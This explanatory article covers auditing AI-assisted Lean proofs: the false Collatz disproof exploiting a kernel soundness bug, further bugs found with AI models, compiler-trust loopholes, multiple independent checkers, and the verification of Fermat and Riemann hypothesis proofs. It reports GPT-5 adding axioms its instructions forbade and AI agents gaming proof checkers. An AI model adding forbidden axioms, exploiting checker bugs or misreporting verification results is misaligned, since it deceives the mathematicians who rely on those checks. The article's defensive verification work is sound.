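Better tools can help people find the relevant definitions. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI systems have formalized, lets readers click from a term to its definition. The site warns that people still have to check whether the statements are faithful. Tau Ceti's maintainers say they are working on ways to audit long chains of definitions quickly.

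### Definitions that other people reuse

Some mistakes that make no difference to the classification could cause errors in other projects. If the names of Co₂ and Co₃ were swapped, Axiom's theorem would be unaffected, but a project that imported `Co2` would be working with the wrong group.

Guu gives a simpler example, a definition `IsPrime` with an unnoticed requirement that a prime be greater than 3. Lean will then accept a proof that every prime leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and other people may build on this result without noticing that the definition excludes 2 and 3. One remedy is to try to prove familiar facts. The theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor could not be proved, because 2 would have no prime factor under this definition. Guu calls the accumulation of unchecked definitions "semantic debt".

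In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see reuse as the main reason to formalize theorems that nobody seriously doubts. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing that a human team was already working to formalize. The team tried to clean up the code for the 8-dimensional case, then found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues think that Anthropic's Fermat proof, though impressive, probably has little lasting value either.

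Axiom's proof has done better on this measure, since Guu reused its definition of the Monster within a month. But reuse creates more auditing work. Axiom had used newer versions of Lean and Mathlib than the vertex algebra library, so Guu had to move that library to compatible versions. Such an update can change a definition while everything still compiles, so an audit of the old version doesn't cover the new one. Guu's proof now depends on a modified copy of the library, and nobody has yet settled who will maintain that copy or review its later versions.

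## The false Collatz disproof and other failures of the proof checker

On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a second checker accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, so a disproof must show that some number never does. A statement audit would be easy, since the conjecture takes only a few lines of Lean, but it could not have exposed the fault in Kumar's proof.

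### From a false disproof to a proof of everything

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that has no valid proof, and reported the bug. The Lean FRO pushed a fix one hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. A proof of `False` is the worst case because every other statement follows from it. To see why, suppose that someone has proved both a statement P and its negation. Since P holds, "P or Q" holds too, whatever Q is. But P is also false, so Q must be the part that is true. Lean users can take this step in one line:

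```
theorem anything (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

Once `False` has been proved, the same line would prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation or any other statement. Kumar's proof therefore gave no information about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture's fame may have helped expose the problem, though, since a false proof of an obscure lemma would probably have attracted less scrutiny.

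The bug was that the kernel did not fully check definitions of nested inductive types with phantom parameters, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. For example, every natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. A phantom parameter is an input that the definition accepts but never uses.

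Ordinary Lean source code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean's frontend checks these inputs before the kernel receives them. The proof had to use a metaprogram, a program that builds Lean code, to send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls some people's suggestion to restrict metaprograms misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify its memory. That seems right. Lean has a small kernel so that nobody needs to trust the rest of the system, which means the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

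De Moura also stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a hole in Lean's logic. A hole in the logic would affect every correct checker, but another checker can catch a programming mistake if someone runs it. Comparator alone gave no protection because it relied only on the official kernel at the time.

### Why the second checker accepted the proof

The second checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. It did not have the kernel's bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated one. The proof contained a faulty expression that the old nanoda would accept, in a place the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

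Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had recently become available. Either way, public bug reports make outdated checkers easier to fool, so using current versions matters almost as much as using several checkers.

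Using two checkers protects much better against accidental errors than against a deliberate search for bugs. If each checker wrongly accepts one accidentally faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. But a person or model searching for weaknesses needs only to find one bug in each checker and write a proof that exploits both, as Kumar's proof did.

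Checkers can also share a bug. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Carneiro's larger aim is to prove in Lean that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that this work had already exposed one earlier soundness bug. The proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks that trying to finish that part would have revealed the Collatz bug.

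Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote on July 30 in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel. Checking a proof again later requires storing it as an object, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

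Isabelle follows an older design in which only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. Paulson argues that systems that store proofs tend to put too much into the kernel. The Collatz bug fits this criticism, because Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, while Isabelle/HOL derives them from simpler principles outside its kernel. But Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

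The comparison with the spare car is a little unfair, because nanoda's bug already had a fix when Kumar published. Better evidence that a second checker helps came within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This deliberate testing shows that nanoda would have stopped several possible false theorems, but not that it has ever stopped one that someone was about to rely on.

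### Eight soundness bugs in a month

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs between July 22 and August 21, 2026, not counting one more that they classed as a possible soundness issue.

| Release | Bug | Found by | Protection from other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July 22 | Usable only by a program running in the kernel's own process | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
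| 4.32.2, July 28 | Nested inductive types (the Collatz case) | Kumar and Gopinathan | Current nanoda caught it, lean4lean did not |
| 4.33.0, August 10 | Three bugs, in modules, type levels and internal names | Selsam with an OpenAI model | nanoda caught all three |
| 4.33.1, August 21 | Answers about equality depended on earlier questions | Selsam with OpenAI models | nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.1, August 21 | Incomplete test of whether something is a proposition | Selsam with OpenAI models | nanoda missed it; lean4lean is believed to be unaffected |
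| 4.33.1, August 21 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Selsam with OpenAI models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Hulin's bug added little to the existing danger. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* points out that a malicious program inside the kernel's process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, of the four bugs first fixed in the next two releases, only the Collatz bug and the one about type levels could get past Comparator when it used only the official kernel.

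The equality bug is more interesting because each of the kernel's results was correct. To check a proof, the kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never calls different things equal, but it sometimes misses an equality. It might find that a = b and b = c, but fail to find that a = c when checking this directly. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal, so it would accept a = c if it had already checked a = b and b = c.

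Answers that change with the order of the questions can be dangerous even if every yes is true, because the kernel also generates the rules for reasoning about an inductive type. A specially constructed input could make it produce a rule that did not match its own type, and one could derive `False` from that mismatch. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, the developers replaced the groups with a plain record of the pairs already tested. The kernel now also rechecks the rules it generates, which it previously added without rechecking.

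The test for propositions is the clearest example of two checkers sharing a bug. Lean treats any two proofs of one proposition as interchangeable, so it must block the extraction of ordinary data from a proof. Otherwise, extracting 0 from one proof and 1 from another would prove that 0 = 1. The official kernel sometimes skipped this safeguard when it failed to determine whether something was a proposition. Nanoda accepted the same invalid proof, although it is separate code in another programming language.

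The counter bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that the kernel runs on. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object, and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so a very large number of references to one object could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to make the kernel read memory that the runtime had already freed. The fix makes the counter stop at its limit.

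The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* also describes the last three bugs and says that triggering any of them requires a deliberately constructed input. The same is true of the earlier five, so none of the eight is known to have affected a proof written in good faith.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests proof checkers against each other, provides some direct evidence for this too. Its tests include Mathlib, which the repaired official kernel accepted in late November, as did nanoda, lean4lean and two newer kernels. If a proof in that copy of Mathlib had depended on one of the eight bugs, at least the repaired kernel should have rejected it.

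A separate problem could in principle affect honest users. Lean uses the GMP library for exact arithmetic on large numbers, and GMP versions before 6.3.0 had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2. The August release note doesn't mention any false theorem caused by these bugs, and a checker that doesn't use GMP would catch such a theorem.

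The word "honest" is less reassuring when an AI wrote the proof. A mathematician who gets stuck is unlikely to attack the kernel, but an AI agent may keep trying anything that could make Lean accept its code. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 added axioms that its instructions had explicitly ruled out. The Lean Language Reference therefore classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, whatever the model or its user intended.

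In his November post for the Xena Project, Buzzard takes a middle position. He rejects both the view that a paper with Lean code must be correct and the view that Lean checks provide little assurance because the kernel had a soundness bug and may have more, and AI systems look for loopholes. The record so far supports him. The Collatz proof is the only one of these exploits known to have circulated as a solution to an open problem, and it lasted three days. Mistranslated statements are a far more common problem, as the hundreds of defects in the benchmarks for Lean provers show.

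### When a proof trusts the compiler

Some Lean proofs deliberately rely on more than the kernel. The command `decide` proves a statement by computing whether it is true, with the kernel checking the calculation. This can be very slow. The command `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom asserting the result:

```
theorem remainder : 2 ^ 20 % 7 = 4 := by native_decide
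```

The kernel doesn't repeat this calculation, so anyone who accepts the theorem must trust Lean's compiler and every part of its libraries that substitutes faster code for a definition. If the fast code and the definition disagree, a user can prove a statement by running the code and prove its negation from the definition.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a string. Only when the starting position was extremely large, the function gave an empty string according to its definition but the whole original string when compiled. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks beside the theorem.

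The kernel had correctly derived Fermat's Last Theorem from a false axiom, so this was not a kernel bug. Lean's developers merged a fix for the function's memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement itself five days after the report. The flaw was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

A reader could have spotted the problem by running `#print axioms`. For the false Fermat proof, the command lists the three standard axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Since Lean 4.29.0, each calculation that relies on compiled code has its own axiom with `_native` in its name. Older versions used one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so the list showed that a proof relied on compiled code but not how many times or for which calculations.

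The program that produces the axiom list once had a bug, which the developers have fixed. It didn't follow references from one axiom to another, so the list for a `native_decide` proof could omit `Lean.trustCompiler`, according to an older release note in the Lean Language Reference.

Independent checkers can't determine whether an axiom introduced by `native_decide` is true, because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. Comparator rejects the proof unless the axiom is on the permitted list. Using `native_decide` is still legitimate, but a proof that relies on it for an important result needs either a separate check of the calculation or a replacement for that step that the kernel can verify.

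### Changes to the recommended checks

An older version of the Lean Language Reference already recommended Comparator for proofs that might be malicious, but noted that the tool used only the official kernel. It gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples of high-risk situations. The current version adds "unaligned AI" to the list. It recommends always using Comparator for proofs that might be malicious, with the `--paranoid` option so that several kernels have to accept the proof.

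The five kernels that now come with Lean are less independent than their number suggests:

| Kernel | Language | What it shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's runtime |
| nanoda | Rust | Separate code, but it made the same mistake about propositions |
| lean4lean | Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, and a port of the official code for inductive types |
| con-leche | Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime |
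| con-ron | Rust | con-leche's checking algorithm |

The last two are new. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that the kernel is consistent. As de Moura explains, the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, in which every accepted theorem is true. `False` is true in no model, so a kernel with this property can't accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

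The guarantee assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency. The guarantee is also slightly circular, because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, although a false proof would have to exploit a remaining bug in that kernel to pass.

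A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime, like the overflowing counter, could also make con-leche go wrong. In an earlier version of his paper *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro grants that there are reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean. To address this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, then proved that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. The pair is useful because con-leche's algorithm has a proof behind it and con-ron runs that algorithm on different software.

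The Lean Kernel Arena gives some idea of how hard it is to write a checker without mistakes. In late November it had 36 entries, some of them variants of one program, and tested each on 97 invalid proofs. Nine entries accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. None of the five kernels that come with Lean accepted any, though con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on three. Passing these tests is a modest guarantee, because the invalid proofs mostly test for faults that people have already thought of, including the Collatz bug.

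A checker can also reject a valid proof. The Arena has a test called `navier-stokes-euler`, apparently OpenAI's code for those equations. The official kernel, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron accept it, but the Arena's version of lean4lean rejects it. This is one of seven valid tests on which that version gave the wrong answer or no verdict. When checkers disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong. The majority can be wrong, since the official kernel and lean4lean both had the bug behind the Collatz disproof and would have outnumbered an up-to-date nanoda.

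More checking takes little computing time. The Arena estimates that the official kernel needs about 11 minutes of processor time for the Navier–Stokes test and 34 for Mathlib, and con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Some Comparator configurations in OpenAI's October release omit nanoda, but anyone with the exported proofs can run nanoda on them without OpenAI's help. This is the main argument for storing the exported proofs despite Paulson's objection.

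## Checking the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million. Their statements are far simpler to audit than that of the classification of finite simple groups, because Mathlib already had a reviewed definition of each. The remaining work was to compile the code, compare its statements with Mathlib's, recheck the proofs and, for the Riemann hypothesis, find out how the proof works.

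### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In outline, the proof assumes for contradiction that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some nonzero whole numbers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 5. The curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would then have very unusual properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve comes from a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then produces a second modular form, of a kind that does not exist.

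Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents formalized a later version of this argument between August 7 and 17, 2026. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. According to Anthropic, Comparator confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement. Nanoda also checked the proof.

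The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, and this caught several false ones. A false lemma could waste effort but could not invalidate the final theorem, because the proof can use a lemma only after Lean has accepted a proof of it. A true lemma that doesn't mean what was intended cannot invalidate the theorem either, since Lean checks how the proof uses the lemma as it is actually stated.

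It could harm someone who reuses the lemma elsewhere. The code proves several famous theorems, including Ribet's, only in the special cases that the argument needs, so a project that imports one of them needs to audit the statement for itself. It was also not always obvious which published argument the code follows. On the sixth day, after a remark by a human reviewer, Claude reread the finished statements to work out which of Barry Mazur's arguments it had used, and concluded that it had followed a 1977 paper rather than one from 1978.

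Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox on his own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. According to his Xena Project post, he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. Buzzard then said that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

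The machine came from the company whose work Buzzard was checking, which is not ideal. But the code is public, so anyone with similar hardware can repeat the build.

### Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ. When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which extends in exactly one way to a complex-differentiable function on the whole complex plane except s = 1. The hypothesis is that every zero of ζ other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. It implies the best possible bound on the difference between the number of primes up to a given size and its expected value.

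Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released his proof on November 20, 2026. He had found it with Claude, and published it as 175,187 Lean files with a four-page note but no paper. The headline theorem uses Mathlib's one-line definition. Spread over several lines, with the hypotheses in a different order, it amounts to this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
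    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

An arrow follows each hypothesis, and the conclusion comes last. In words, let s be a complex number that is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2(n + 1) for n = 0, 1, 2, …. If ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The clause with `n` excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Without this clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample. Replacing `ℕ` with `ℂ` there would be a much worse mistake, because every complex number is −2(n + 1) for some complex n. No s would meet the hypotheses, so the theorem would be vacuous.

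The clause `s ≠ 1` is there because Mathlib assigns a default value to ζ(1), which is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Mathlib's construction happens to make this value (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who wrote that construction, report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that Loeffler's first announced formal statement of the hypothesis lacked this clause, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the default value had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the statement without the clause would have been false.

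The clause is redundant because the value is not 0. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which examines the statement clause by clause, includes a Lean proof that the versions with and without the clause are equivalent.

An auditor also has to check that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but doesn't need to read its construction. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the infinite sum where the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from s = 1.

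Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports another useful test. Together with an existing Lean formalization, Alpöge's proof yields Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than this:

e^γ · n · log log n

The limit of 5,040 is necessary, since the divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, more than the formula's value of about 19,237. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't involve ζ or complex numbers, so someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can audit this statement instead. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been vacuous, it would not have helped derive the inequality.

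### Three statements that Mathlib did not supply

Alpöge's main file contains four more theorems, whose statements come from the release itself. One is the Riemann hypothesis again in slightly different notation. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which have the form χ(1) + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …, where the coefficients χ(n) repeat in a particular kind of pattern. They help describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. One of the three definitions, with the notation slightly simplified, is:

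```
def DirichletLZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ (q : ℕ) [NeZero q] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ q) (s : ℂ),
    χ.LFunction s = 0 → 0 < s.re ∧ s.re < 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Changing the strict inequality `0 < s.re` to `0 ≤ s.re` would make the statement false. For q = 2, let χ be 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The L-function is then (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), which is zero at s = 2πi/log 2, or about 9.06i, where the real part is 0. Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean that the non-strict version is false, and that even the version restricted to primitive characters (those that don't come from a shorter pattern) needs the strict inequality because of zeros at s = 0.

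These statements are still short and build on Mathlib's definition of an L-function, so a number theorist who reads Lean can audit them quickly. They cover fewer L-functions than readers may expect from the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", which many people also use for broader families.

### The checks on the first day

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks run at MIT on the day of the release. By 22:05 UTC, the page listed these results:

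| Check | Result | Time or hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Latest con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison of statements | All five match | Finished at 21:19 UTC |
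| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Official kernel on the exported proof | Still running | One thread |
| Comparator | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running | Kernels partly on one thread |
| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | |
| lean4lean as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the files | |

The command `#print axioms` listed only the three standard axioms for all five theorems. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build with the official ones and found them identical byte for byte. That rules out the simple trick of shipping a doctored Mathlib in which `riemannZeta` means something else.

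Most of the problems came from software limits. lean4lean could not finish checking five modules because some long calculations reached its default step limit. It accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The shipped version of lean4lean was written for a newer core library than the one Alpöge had used. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron did not check the proof because it contains a reflexive inductive type, whose elements can contain functions that return other elements of the same type. The latest version of con-leche supports that type.

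Nanoda and con-leche could split their work among dozens of threads, but Lean's own kernel checks an export on a single thread, so its runs were still unfinished at the end of the day. Comparator was also still waiting for its kernels to finish.

By the morning of November 22, according to Maier, con-ron had also accepted the export, and another build inside a sandbox had produced an export identical to the original. But the official kernel's runs over the export were still going, as was the kernel stage of Comparator, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. As of early December, nobody appears to have published the outcome of those runs.

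Even without them, there is little reason to doubt the proof, because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately. Maier reports that Robin's inequality passed a full Comparator run, which should also have covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on which the inequality depends.

A shorter proof has since passed the complete test. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that `lake comparator --paranoid` accepted it the next day after a five-hour run. Six kernels accepted it, counting the default and paranoid versions of Lean's kernel separately. The University of Waterloo's cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

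The two proofs use the same text for all five statements but different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions are unchanged but some of the definitions they depend on differ, and has not formally proved the two versions equivalent. The run on the short proof therefore certifies the statement only under the newer Mathlib. The meaning of ζ is very unlikely to have changed, because Mathlib's theorems about the function determine it.

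### The cost of rechecking

Checking an exported proof takes much less computing because there is no need to compile the 175,187 modules first. Sutherland's export is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Running Comparator on it takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space, while con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. Most laptops don't have that much memory, but a university department can easily find a machine that does.

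People who use the export don't have to trust Sutherland's build, because the file contains a complete proof. If a checker accepts the file and the theorem in it matches Mathlib's, the theorem is true however the file was made. A faulty build could only produce a file that fails these checks or a different valid proof. The file's SHA-256 hash helps show that the proof is Alpöge's.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so the same company's models helped to write the proof and to test it. A model could in principle misreport a result, but both published their logs or scripts, Rubinstein started separately from Alpöge's archive, and Claude only had to start the programs that produced the verdicts. Humans wrote most of two of those programs, nanoda and lean4lean.

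People also had to fix a small bookkeeping problem. Maier notes that one module compiles slightly differently from build to build without changing the proof, so someone comparing every compiled file could see a mismatch and suspect tampering. Dozens of people nevertheless reproduced the same exported proof.

### The certification

The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* on November 21, a day after the release. In this joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed, they expressed "full confidence" in the proof and went through Buzzard's four questions. The Fermat proof can be set beside it:

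| Question | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Yes, it is Mathlib's reviewed definition | Yes, it is Mathlib's reviewed definition |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, for Buzzard on the borrowed machine | Yes, for dozens of people |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Comparator matched it with Mathlib's | Comparator and con-leche both matched it with Mathlib's |
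| Does the code exploit a kernel bug? | nanoda accepted the proof too | Several other checkers accepted the proof too |

For the third question, the communities wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, so Alpöge's code had no influence on what counted as success.

The answer to the fourth question lists the official kernel among the programs that had accepted the export, but Maier reported that the kernel's runs over the export were still unfinished a day later. The communities may have meant the kernel's check of the separate modules, which Sutherland had recorded as complete.

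The communities certified the Riemann hypothesis but did not mention the three statements about Dirichlet L-functions. The machine checks covered all five theorems equally, so only the interpretation of those three statements lacks the communities' endorsement. Rubinstein's verification page explains why the three statements express the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

All this took about a day because experts had already done the slow work of settling the definition of `RiemannHypothesis`. They did it without time pressure, before there was a proof to check, and they found and fixed the problem at s = 1. An AI system could have substituted an easier statement only by changing Mathlib's definition, and both comparison tools would have detected the change.

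### Checkers that come with a proof

Agreement among ordinary checkers is weaker evidence if they share a mistake, and it does not rule out a flaw in Lean's logic, because they all implement that logic. The correctness proof of con-leche addresses both problems.

This was particularly useful for Alpöge's code, some of which skips the checks that Lean's frontend usually makes and leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. Skipping them is legitimate, but an exploit would probably skip them too. Breitner considers the danger theoretical so far, having never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. With a checker that has been proved correct, nobody has to rely on his experience.

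Breitner had first tried another design. On July 30, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would use a small proof system for set theory to justify every step of every check. If [e] is the set that a Lean expression e stands for, the program had to prove that [e] = [e′] whenever it simplified e to e′, and that [e] is a member of [t] whenever it worked out that e has type t.

With this design, each successful check comes with its own justification, so nobody needs to know that the checker is correct in general. The program eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. For example, before simplifying a function applied to an input, it had to confirm again that the input had the right type. Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks. con-leche instead has a single proof about the program, which covers every input.

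The approach does not seem to have made checking much slower. On the Riemann proof, con-leche was more than eight times as fast as nanoda and used fewer threads.

Con-leche is guaranteed never to accept a false theorem, but it may reject a valid proof, as the shipped version did here. A rejection is inconvenient but safe, and someone can then extend the program. The guarantee also covers only Lean's logic. If Mathlib's definition had contained `ℂ` instead of `ℕ`, con-leche would have been correct to accept a trivial proof of it.

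### Explaining a proof that has no paper

Alpöge drafted a prose version of the argument with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. According to Maier, Alpöge says openly that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. So the mathematicians who certified the proof knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could explain why.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that releasing no paper has one advantage, which is that Alpöge's code has no written proof to differ from. Bastounis and colleagues found places where OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes differs from the written proof. People who write explanations of Alpöge's code will face the reverse problem, since each explanation will have to match either the code or a new argument that readers can check for themselves.

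Torres also says that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results, all announced on the same day, by how thoroughly people had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations came first, a readable but incomplete argument about Navier–Stokes came second, and the Lean-only proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis came last. Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the Lean proof to take years.

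Some of the outline is already clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. A central object is a sum over prime powers with its expected size subtracted:

G(y) = ∑ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over n up to y, and Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. Every zero of ζ adds to G a wave whose height grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. If all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, then G(y) grows no faster than a constant times √y. But a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of height about y^0.6, and G would sometimes be much larger than that bound.

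The proof therefore needs an upper bound on such sums that is only slightly larger than √y. The bound only has to hold for all y between Y and Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. An analytic argument then shows that no zero has a real part above 1/2. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none lie to the left of it either.

Those last steps are fairly standard, and the atlas includes separate Lean checks of them that take the upper bound as a hypothesis. The upper bound is the hard part. Its proof uses chains of about √y theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and draws on several large areas of number theory. For this part the atlas mostly points to places in the code.

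Rubinstein has gone into more detail for the zeta function in a first working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound of this kind and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the upper bound to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader can thus see what would have to be true, but must rely on the Lean code for the 13 hypotheses and on the guide to have translated them correctly.

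*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of all 17,374,215 lines of the proof. It colors each file by its predicted area of mathematics, but the predictions match a language model's reading only about half the time. The map also shows where the steps in Alpöge's note seem to occur in the code, based on one GitHub user's searches and partial reading.

Sernau's rewriting may be the best progress so far. It reduced the original 17 million lines to a compact edition less than a two-hundredth as long, and to a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had expected when he predicted that others would soon simplify the argument. Even the compact edition is much too long to read like a paper, but a mathematician can search it for the main lemmas with far less effort than the original.

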